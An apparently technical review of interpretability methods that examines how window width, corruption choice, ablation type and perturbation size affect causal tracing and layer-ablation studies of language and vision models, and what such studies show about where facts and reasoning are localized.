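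To find out whether attention or MLPs were responsible, Meng and colleagues first restored one attention or MLP output at a time. Because this had "generally negligible effects", they then restored ten neighbouring MLP outputs together, from four layers before the plotted layer to five layers after it. The effect peaked at 6.6 points when the plotted layer was 17, so restoring the MLPs of layers 13 to 22 recovered about a third of the lost probability. The peak doesn't show that restoring layer 17's MLP alone would have had this effect, or that this MLP mattered more than the other nine.

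Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs across a range of middle layers, rather than layer 17 in particular, recall facts about the subject. They conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Two of their comparisons support a role for the MLPs as a group. Restoring ten attention outputs at the same token had an effect of only 1.6 points, and the number of layers can't explain the difference between this and the MLP effect. When they froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the residual stream at one of the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those layers depend on later MLPs to produce the answer. Freezing attention instead did not have a comparable effect.

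### How overlapping windows smooth the curve

Moving a ten-layer window forward by one layer replaces only one of its ten members. If the effects of single layers simply add up, with e(l) as the effect of layer l and W(l) as the value plotted there, then for the windows in causal tracing:

W(l+1) − W(l) = e(l+6) − e(l−4)

The curve therefore changes gradually unless the layer that enters differs greatly from the layer that leaves.

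Consider two invented networks. In one, restoring MLP 6 alone recovers 10 points and no other MLP matters. In the other, MLPs 4 to 8 recover 2 points each. Windows of five layers give these curves:

| Layer at the centre | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only layer 6 matters | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 4 to 8 matter equally | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

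Both curves reach 10 at layer 6. But the network with one important layer produces a plateau five layers wide, while the network in which layer 6 is no more important than its neighbours produces a distinct peak there.

Real curves show this smearing too. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL in windows of five layers, the first three points of the curve were high. They attribute this to the layer 0 MLP, which strongly affects the model's output on any task. Exactly three of the windows contain that MLP, so one component accounts for all three high points.

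Smoothing can also make random variation look like a pattern. If the effects of single layers were independent random numbers, neighbouring ten-layer windows would still correlate at 0.9, and windows five layers apart at 0.5. A plot would show broad, smooth bumps. Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts, so their peak is unlikely to be noise, but it is less precise than a curve with 48 points suggests, because only four full windows of ten fit into 48 layers without overlapping.

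The windows at the ends of the network were also smaller, with six MLPs in the one plotted at layer 0 and five in the one at the last layer. The smaller dose alone lowers the curve at both ends, but it affects only the first four and last five points, so it can't explain a peak at layer 17.

Patching a window of tokens can have a similar effect. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images, found that patching more token positions at once sometimes gave smoother curves across the layers. It attributes this mainly to patching too much rather than to better localization.

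### Comparing joint patches with single ones

Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching a window of layers together has a larger effect than the sum of patching each layer separately. They restored each MLP of GPT-2 XL alone, at the last token of the subject, and added up the effects within each window. For example, with a width of five, the sum for layer 4 covers layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect of restoring a whole window. The table gives their results for the noise and the probability measure that Meng and colleagues used.

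| Window width | Joint peak divided by summed peak | Part of the joint peak missing from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 43% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 37% |

Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. With other widths, measures and types of corruption, the peak from patching neighbouring layers together was typically at least 20% higher than the peak from summing their separate effects. The MLPs therefore interact, in the sense that their effects are not additive.

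However, the sum of the single-layer effects already accounted for more than half of each joint peak. Even without any interaction between layers, a ten-layer window would look far more important than a single layer because it restores ten outputs. The ratios also compare only peak heights. If joint patching raised every point on the curve by the same factor, the peak would be higher but no more specific to its location. Zhang and Nanda judge from their plots that wider windows also make the effect look more concentrated, but the ratios don't measure this.

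They suggest two reasons for the interaction. One is that a window blocks corrupted information. If only the MLP of layer 15 is restored, the MLPs of layers 16 and 17 still respond to the corrupted input and may add misleading information, whereas a window overwrites their outputs too. The other is that several MLPs may together carry out a step that none could perform alone, such as strongly raising the score of the right answer.

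The ratios fit both explanations, which have different implications for localization. Blocking corrupted information could raise the peak even if the layers don't compute anything together. If they do, patching the window correctly detects the shared computation, and patching the layers one at a time underestimates their importance.

Measuring in probabilities may add to the effect. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 8.5% and that restoring any one of ten MLPs raises its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 0.1, with no interaction between the MLPs in log-odds. Restoring one MLP then raises the probability by about 0.8 percentage points, and the ten separate gains sum to 8.1 points. Restoring all ten together raises it by 11.7 points, or 1.4 times as much. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also found higher joint peaks when they used the difference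 between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

They advise patching single layers first, and using windows only if the single-layer effects seem small. Researchers should then interpret the result as the joint effect of the whole window.

### The choice of corruption

The way researchers corrupt the prompt can change the peak even more than joint patching does. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and kept the window width the same in each comparison. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. With windows of five layers, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak barely stood out when they replaced the subject.

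One possible reason is that noise produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The heads that copy the name normally gave it 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring an earlier group of heads then recovered less than half as much of the model's preference for the right name as it did when the prompt was corrupted by swapping names. The effect of a restoration in a noisy run may therefore partly reflect how well it repairs an unnatural disturbance.

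In GPT-J, however, replacing the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. These tests patched one MLP at a time, so the type of corruption can change an apparent location even without windows. A high peak in a causal trace could therefore come from the window's width, the corruption, or both.

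### When single layers show almost nothing

If a function is spread over several layers, patching them one at a time may miss it. Marín raises this possibility in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), after finding no clear site for the difference between right and wrong answers. Marín gave models 300 questions with either a correct or an incorrect one-word answer attached. For each layer, Marín copied the residual stream from the run with the correct answer into the run with the incorrect answer and measured how much of the correct answer's logit returned, with 1 meaning full recovery.

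In LLaMA-2 13B, average recovery was about zero in every part of the network. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.23 in the early layers, 0.21 in the middle layers and 0.16 in the late layers, with standard deviations of almost 1. Marín concludes that the function may be distributed, or local but undetected, and that patching several consecutive layers could help decide between these possibilities.

However, the design makes the near-zero result hard to interpret. Both runs contain the same question, and each token in these models can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the activations should be identical in both runs until the attached answer. Copying the residual stream at the answer's token should reproduce the correct run from that layer on, giving a recovery of 1 at any layer. Copying it only at earlier tokens should change nothing. Neither outcome would show whether the function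 is local or distributed. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2, as a software artefact because it recovered fully at every layer, including the first, but a patch at the answer's token should produce full recovery. StableLM-2's recovery was also above 1 on average for some questions, which does suggest a fault. The study is therefore weak evidence that single-layer patches miss distributed functions.

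*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of an effect that became visible when a window was patched. They trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing down the intermediate results. They then copied activations from a run with different numbers into the original run and measured how far the right answer's logit fell. Patching the residual stream at one layer and one token had only marginal effects, so they patched blocks of two layers by two tokens. The effects then formed a diagonal, moving to later layers with each step of the calculation.

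A block of this size replaces four activations instead of one, so we should expect a stronger effect from the dose alone. Lin and colleagues also chose the size after seeing the single-patch results, partly because it showed the pattern best. But different block sizes gave broadly similar patterns, and the researchers avoided larger blocks because these might inflate the result. In a larger model, which they used to study a different question, single patches were strong enough.

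A separate test, which doesn't depend on patch size, supports Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the model calculates step by step. Each step of the problem took up six tokens. When they limited attention to the current token and the five before it, the model could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once attention could reach the result of the previous step.

Patching a window of layers is easier to justify when it leads to the same conclusion as patching single layers. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied how two models read the value of a bar in a chart. They changed one feature of the chart, such as the bar's height or the legend colours, and restored the original activations at the tokens for that feature. The effect of restoring them faded in earlier layers for the legend than for the bar's height or the axis scale.

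Niu and colleagues then repeated the test with windows of two and four layers, because patching one layer at a time could underestimate how long the information remains accessible. As expected, wider windows restored more of the original answer, but the legend's effect still faded before those of the bar and the axis. Each comparison used the same width for every feature, so the number of layers can't explain this order.

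Two studies can patch windows of the same width and still apply very different doses if one patches the residual stream and the other patches MLP outputs, as in causal tracing. Overwriting a token's residual stream at layer 10 already replaces everything that earlier layers contributed to it. Overwriting it again at layer 11 removes only what has changed in between, for example through information arriving from unpatched tokens. In a window of MLP outputs, each additional layer replaces one more contribution.

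### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in a single MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. ROME worked well. Researchers chose which layer to edit using causal traces averaged across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) then asked whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates the fact being edited.

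"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J with windows of five MLPs, and edited each fact at several of the model's 28 layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that engineers usually edit, yet edits at those usual layers still succeeded.

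Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's poor results at the last layer. Its average score was above 96% at every other layer tested, so there was little variation among those layers for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

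Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even there, it added only about 3 points. Using the same corrupted input for tracing and editing seems to strengthen the link between them slightly, but not enough to make tracing a useful guide.

Window width is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other tracing widths and reached the same conclusion. Editing five layers at once, to match the five that tracing had restored, didn't improve the agreement. Restricting the analysis to facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so that the edits covered all of those layers, didn't improve it either.

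Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override information from several others. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with helping to identify the subject's last token as important. ROME works better there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many middle layers could store the same fact fits these results fairly well, although edits also succeeded far outside the middle layers.

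*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* later found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the full model. If an edit can succeed almost anywhere, its success is little evidence for or against the traced location. Tracing and editing may measure different things, which would also explain the partial mismatch that Park and Jo found.

Localization methods can disagree even when researchers patch only one layer at a time. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examined why models fail when their input is altered. Restoring activations from the unaltered input worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B, but the internal signal of the coming failure became clear only in late layers. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, patches in the early and middle thirds of the network rescued 73.1% and 71.1% of the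 failed examples, compared with 42.3% in the late third. Random control patches rescued 20.5%, so part of the benefit may not depend on the content of the patch.

The editing dispute therefore doesn't settle whether windows exaggerate localization. Hase and colleagues tested whether facts with larger tracing effects are edited more successfully, and a window could double every fact's peak without changing that relationship. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of joint and single patches is better evidence on width. It shows that windows can raise the peak well above the sum of the single-layer effects, but not how much of the increase comes from genuine interaction between layers.

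## Do two ablations of the same number of layers disturb the model equally?

Two ablations that remove the same number of layers can disturb a model by very different amounts. Some layers add longer vectors to the residual stream than others, and some replacement values shift the stream further than others. Even perturbations of equal length can do different amounts of damage, depending on where they enter the network and what information they remove.

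### Why equal numbers can hide unequal doses

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares the length of the vector that each layer adds to the stream, h(l+1) − h(l), with the length of the stream. This relative size is often more informative than the length alone, because each attention block and MLP rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so removing a vector of length 1 matters more in a stream of length 2 than in one of length 20.

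We should expect contributions to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) models each layer as adding an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths of such vectors add up on average, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. After 16 layers its length is about 4, and layer 17 must write a vector of about that length to overwrite it. If it does, skipping layer 17 moves the stream four times as far as skipping layer 1, even though each ablation removes one layer. Trained transformers do show this growth.

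The replacement value also affects the size of the disturbance. Let x be a component's output on one input, μ its average output, and σ² the average squared distance between x and μ. Let x′ be its output on another, independently drawn input.

| Method | Vector added to the stream | Average squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | μ − x | σ² |
| Resample ablation | x′ − x | 2σ² |
| Zero ablation | −x | σ² + \|μ\|² |

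Resampling gives 2σ² because x and x′ both vary around μ, and their variances add. The perturbation is therefore typically √2 (about 1.4) times as long as under mean ablation. Zero ablation also removes the average output, so it moves the stream furthest of the three whenever μ is longer than σ.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders prefer mean and resample ablation because these methods delete only information that varies between inputs.

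The choice of replacement output can change a result substantially. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin kept only the components that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced the output of all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when each output was replaced with zero, but in only 3% when it was replaced with the component's output on another input. Both tests replaced the same components, so neither their number nor their location can explain the difference. Oskin attributes the higher figure to zeroing, which also deletes the components that oppose the prediction.

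### Shuffling a perturbation to keep its size

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* matches perturbation size by choosing different components for the control. Kousar and Zia instead disturb each block twice, once with the real ablation and once with a scrambled version of it, so every block has a control at its own depth.

They tested three sizes of MambaVision, called T, S and B, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 classes. Each block in the part of the network they studied has a mixer, which uses either attention or Mamba. They replaced one mixer's output x with its average x̄ over 256 reference images, which adds the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the stream.

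For the null, they left the mixer's output in place and added Δ with its channels (the individual numbers in the vector) shuffled. For example, if Δ is (3, 0, −4), a shuffled version might be (−4, 3, 0). Both have length 5 and enter the stream at the same point, but the shuffled vector no longer cancels what the mixer computed. They used ten different shuffles for each block.

A second null flips the signs of randomly chosen channels, which might turn the same vector into (−3, 0, −4). This keeps large values in the channels where they normally occur. It is a weaker control because about half the channels keep the values they had in the real ablation.

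The content effect C is the difference between the two kinds of damage:

C = damage from the real ablation − damage from the null

If C is positive, removing the block's output does more harm than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size at the same place. If C is close to zero, the size and place of the disturbance are enough to explain the damage.

### What the shuffled perturbations reproduced

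In MambaVision-T, removing any one of the 12 mixers lowered accuracy from 82.19% by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled perturbations did almost the same damage. Averaged over the blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. After a pilot run, Kousar and Zia had decided to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as negligible.

The most damaging ablation removed the first attention mixer in the third of the network's four stages and reduced performance by 1.13 points. In an ordinary ablation study, that mixer would have looked like the most important one in the model. But the shuffled perturbations reduced performance by 1.29 points at the same location, so the damage from removing the mixer gives no evidence about what it computes.

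Perturbation size did not explain the damage by itself either. At two positions, the perturbation was about 19% as long as the stream, but removing the attention mixer at one did 0.58 points of damage, while removing the Mamba mixer at the other did 0.08. So location mattered a great deal at a fixed perturbation size, because some parts of the network were more fragile and not because of what the mixers there had computed.

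The fragile positions were the ones with attention mixers. Mixer type and depth coincide in MambaVision, so finding out which causes the fragility would require models that place the two types in different orders.

Kousar and Zia also tested two image networks that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, because a null that always matched the real ablation would be useless. In some blocks of both networks, the real ablation was clearly more harmful than the shuffled one. The largest gap was 4.2 points for DeiT-Small and 1.0 points for Swin-T.

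| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Average C (points) | Blocks with a significant C | Content share R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

The average C can be misleading because positive and negative effects cancel. In DeiT-Small, the average is only −0.108, although individual layers range from −8.7 to +4.2. The evidence for MambaVision-T is stronger than its average alone would provide, because every block's C was within 0.19 of zero.

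A large negative C, as in DeiT-Small's first layer, means the null was far more harmful than the ablation. Removing that layer's attention lowered the score by 1.4 points, while the shuffled perturbations lowered it by 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, which may itself be harmful. This effect is unlikely to explain the close match between null and ablation in MambaVision-T, where the sign-flip null gave an average C of −0.005.

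A single shuffle can also mislead. For Swin-T's first block, C was +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with the average of ten.

Comparing resample ablation with mean ablation checks the role of perturbation size. The two methods ranked the blocks of MambaVision-T almost identically (rank correlation 0.96), but resample ablation did 0.18 points more damage on average. Its damage was about 1.5 times that of mean ablation, close to the factor of √2 we would expect if damage grew in proportion to perturbation size.

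### When the damage itself is small

MambaVision's content effects may be small only because removing its blocks does so little damage. If removing a block does 0.1 points of damage, the real ablation can't do a full point more damage than its null. The margin of 0.10 points is therefore much easier to meet in MambaVision than in DeiT-Small.

Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share, R, which compares the content effects with the damage:

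R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

The sums run over a model's blocks, d is the damage from removing a block, and v is the part of C² expected from sampling noise. R is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage itself.

By this measure MambaVision no longer looks unusual. Its three models score between 0.20 and 0.42, while Swin-T scores 0.24, or 0.44 if we count only its last two stages. DeiT-Small scores 0.91, but only about 0.46 without its first layer. The null was worse than the ablation in that layer, but R squares C and so counts a harmful null in the same way as a harmful ablation. As a result, the layer supplies about three quarters of the sum of squared content effects.

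The result also depends on the measure of performance. Kousar and Zia also recorded how high the right class ranked among the 1,000 options. On that measure, R was 0.06, 0.16 and 0.39 for the three MambaVision models, compared with 0.37 for Swin-T and 0.97 for DeiT-Small. But the log-probability of the right class differed significantly between real and null ablations in almost every block of MambaVision-T. Because the ranking barely differed, Kousar and Zia interpret the difference in log-probability as a change in the model's confidence.

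The close match also depended on the images. When the researchers added noise to 10,000 of them, removing the first Mamba mixer reduced performance by 4.1 points more than its null did. For the attention mixer that had looked most important, the null reduced performance by 4.0 points more than the removal did. A block's content can therefore matter on some inputs even if it hardly matters on clean photographs.

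### Removing all the blocks of one type

The content of the blocks mattered much more when Kousar and Zia removed several at once. In MambaVision-T, removing all six attention mixers caused a drop of 20.58 points, seven times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. They also added shuffled perturbations to all six blocks together to test whether any group of disturbances would compound like this.

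The combined size of several perturbations depends on their directions. Two vectors of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they point the same way, but only to about 1.4 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block's perturbation separately destroys any alignment between them, so the nulls would add up to less than the real ablations. Kousar and Zia therefore also applied the same shuffle to all the blocks in a stage, which keeps the angles between the perturbations.

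| Mixers disturbed in MambaVision-T | Sum of single removals | All removed together | Aligned nulls together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Mamba | 1.06 points | 3.90 points | 1.80 points |
| 6 attention | 2.96 points | 20.58 points | 7.81 points |

Across the three MambaVision models, damage compounded by a factor of 3.7 to 8.4 in the real removals, but by only 1.4 to 2.5 in the aligned nulls. Neither the size of the perturbations nor their alignment explains this gap.

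Redundancy between mixers of the same type is a plausible explanation. The nulls add noise without deleting any mixer's output, so they leave the redundant mixers in place.

However, the nulls reproduced most of the compounding between pairs. Kousar and Zia tested all 66 pairs and found nine significant interactions, all between mixers of the same type and seven of them between direct neighbours. They added aligned nulls for the four strongest, and only one pair compounded significantly more than its null. Some of the positive interaction between neighbouring layers may therefore come from the alignment of the two disturbances, regardless of what the layers compute.

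The large difference between the two types in the table (20.58 points versus 3.90) remains after controlling for perturbation size, but it is still confounded with depth.

A narrower test of the Mamba mixers also had a larger effect when applied to all of them than to one. These mixers adjust how they process a sequence for each image. Replacing the adjustable settings with fixed averages lowered MambaVision-T's score by at most 0.23 points when done in one mixer and by 1.14 points when done in all six. Part of the 1.14-point loss came from settings that vary only with position in the image. Removing only the dependence on the particular image lowered the score by 0.79 points, or 20% of the loss from disabling all six mixers. In the larger models, the shares were 32% and 28%.

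### Measuring dose along the contrast that matters

Measuring a disturbance by its length gives every direction in the stream equal weight, although a task may depend on only one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu propose measuring how far an ablation moves a component along the contrast that the task depends on.

Researchers gave pairs of statements to four language models with seven to nine billion parameters and asked whether each statement was true. One statement in each pair was true and the other false, and the two differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for much of the answer. Replacing the core's activation with its value on the other statement of the pair removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

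Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the other one. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Any value v that an experimenter might put in place of a can then be written as

v = m − (λ/2)Δ

and solving for λ gives the dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Leaving the activation unchanged means v = a, which gives λ = +1 because m − a is half of Δ. Setting v to the midpoint gives λ = 0, and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Swapping in the other statement's activation gives λ = −1. A lower λ therefore means a stronger intervention, unlike a count of layers.

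Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Zero ablation gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. It removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron past its usual value for "false". The table adds a second pair of statements with the same midpoint but a smaller contrast, and uses an assumed average of 3.5 for the neuron over all statements.

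| Replacement value | λ if the activations are 6 and 2 | λ if they are 4.5 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Average (3.5) | −0.25 | −1 |
| Other statement's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | −8 |

Zeroing moves the neuron a shorter distance in the second pair, 4.5 instead of 6, but the dose is four times as large. Ranking the same two ablations by perturbation size can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by λ.

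The same problem appears in real models. Mean ablation gave an average dose near zero, as intended, but the dose reached 5.1 in absolute value for some pairs with a small contrast. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on which kind of statement is randomly drawn. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of two heads that supply the right name in a sentence gave doses outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of prompt pairs at one head and 40% at the other. Removing one head by the same method can therefore be a mild intervention in one case and an extreme one in another.

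### What the dose says about self-repair

Ahmad and colleagues then asked how later parts of the network respond as λ changes. They measured the contribution of a later unit r by swapping its activation for the one from the other statement and recording how much the preference for the right answer fell. Within the range from −1 to +1, they describe this contribution with a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

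own_r is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ_r is the strength of its link to the core. The unit passes on the core's signal if γ_r is positive, but if γ_r is negative it is a counterweight, opposing the core more strongly as the core's signal grows.

One counterweight in the Qwen2.5-7B model has an own_r of −1.79 and a γ_r of −1.16. On the line, its contribution is −2.95 logits in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core is swapped. The unit's link to the core is the same in all three cases. Its contribution always counts against the right answer, but by less when there is less signal for that answer. Someone who compared only the intact and swapped runs would see the contribution rise by 2.3 logits and might mistake this for the unit compensating for the damage.

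This is a simpler explanation for some self-repair, including in the late MLPs that the Hydra effect study found to lower the preferred token's logit less after an ablation. A small drop after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the removed component was unimportant, because part of its contribution had been cancelling an opposing one.

Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because the researchers had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, where seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five that earlier work had classified as backups.

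The figure of 68 out of 81 is evidence of a link to the core, but it doesn't show that the relationship is linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at +½ and −½, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the line is a useful approximation. Beyond λ = −1, the line fails for most units because their response levels off.

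The results also don't rule out true backups, which would be inactive in the intact model and switch on only after damage. The dose axis is harder to apply to whole layers than to single neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number, so every replacement lies on the line through the two original values. A layer's output has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most replacements lie off the line through the two original outputs, so no single λ can describe them.

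### The number of directions removed

Researchers who remove directions from the residual stream instead of layers can at least count the directions they remove. Many train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from the activations, and remove the direction it relies on. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction is usually too small a dose to test whether a model needs the variable.

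Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. Jiang found this pattern in small trained networks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, a probe was perfectly accurate before the ablation, and so was a new probe after it. A model that still works after such an ablation may be using the remaining copy.

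Jiang therefore removed the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated this until no probe beat chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. Removing many directions is harmful in itself, so the control removed the same number of random directions at the same layer. Damage in the table is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost. In the parity task, the model tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones.

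| Model and task | Directions removed | Damage, probe directions | Damage, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 96 of 128 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 of 768 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

On parity, removing a single direction lowered performance by at most 5% in any of the small networks. That result alone would have suggested that the readable information was irrelevant, but removing more directions led to the opposite conclusion.

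In the bracket task, the comparison works well at 32 directions but poorly at 100. As with large sets of layers, overlap is unavoidable, because any two sets of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional space share at least 72 dimensions. Jiang recommends comparing networks at the same, smaller number of directions, because the random control becomes destructive beyond about 32.

Removing the same number of random directions can also be harmless in one setting and severe in another. When about three quarters of them were removed, the small transformer's accuracy did not fall on parity, but on brackets it lost more than half its accuracy above chance. Jiang removed them at the last layer for parity and at the first for brackets, so depth could explain part of this difference.

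Complete removal doesn't always damage the model. In one training run of a small Mamba network, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance on parity, but the network still solved the task. The variable may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read. Most of the other removals were incomplete. In the two larger models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions.

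Removing the same number of directions can perturb the model by different amounts, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Most probe directions carried tens of times as much variation as a random direction. For single directions, Jiang also used random controls whose variation was within 20% of the probe direction's, and removing these did almost no damage. The larger sets had no such control. But on parity, 96 random directions out of 128 contain on average three quarters of the stream's squared length, and removing them did no harm. The size of the perturbation therefore probably doesn't explain the damage from removing the probe directions on parity.

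## Do knowledge and reasoning depend on different layers?

Several recent studies claim that language models recall facts in one part of the network and reason in another. Most removed one layer at a time, so the number of layers removed can't explain why one layer looks more important than another. But comparing two abilities also means comparing two tests, and any damage to a model may lower its score on one test more than on the other.

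### Three claims about reasoning layers

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) place knowledge and retrieval in shallow layers, near the input, and reasoning in deeper ones. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and plotted performance against the index of the pruned layer, which implies that they removed one layer at a time. In Llama, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 points on HellaSwag and up to 80 points on a test of finding the right entry in a set of key-value pairs. Removing a middle or late layer had little effect on either test. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, removing single middle and deep layers caused sharp drops. In Qwen3-8B, the most damaging layers to remove included 6, 23 and 35, with losses of more than 50 points.

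Even these results give mixed support to the claim about depth. The last layer of Qwen3-8B is layer 35, so layer 6 is in the first fifth of the network. In another experiment, Song and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K depends mainly on shallow and middle layers, while deeper layers have a stabilizing role.

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights in one layer at a time to zero in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the base version of each model and three versions trained further by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation (imitating a stronger model's answers). On GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, zeroing layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 or 18 in Llama reduced accuracy the most, by 60 to 80% of its original value. Nearly the same layers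 mattered most in every version. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30%. They conclude that mathematical reasoning, unlike factual recall, needs specialized layers, which form during the model's original training.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places abstract reasoning in the middle layers. The researchers scored attention heads by how much each one combines information with other heads instead of preserving it. In Qwen3-8B, the high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle of the network. Skipping a middle layer also disturbed later layers the most, although this measures changes inside the model, not lost accuracy.

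Zhang and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of heads from another model, Gemma3-12B. Accuracy fell most when they removed the highest-scoring heads first, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. These differences remain when the same number of heads is removed, but depth could explain them, because the high-scoring heads tend to lie in the middle layers and the low-scoring ones in the outer layers. Removing random heads from the same layers would have been a better control. The tasks were mathematical and symbolic, so the results also can't show that these heads serve reasoning more than recall.

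### What removing one layer at a time leaves open

A single-layer sweep provides a rough depth-matched control, because researchers can compare each layer with its neighbours. Layers 15 and 18 of Llama stand out from layers 16 and 17, so depth alone can't explain their importance. The study by Nepal and colleagues therefore provides the best evidence of a location effect among the three studies.

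Removing one layer at a time still doesn't hold the dose constant, because layers 15 and 18 may add longer vectors to the residual stream than their neighbours do. Almost all the damage from removing layer 18 came from removing its MLP, so the length of that MLP's output would be the first thing to check.

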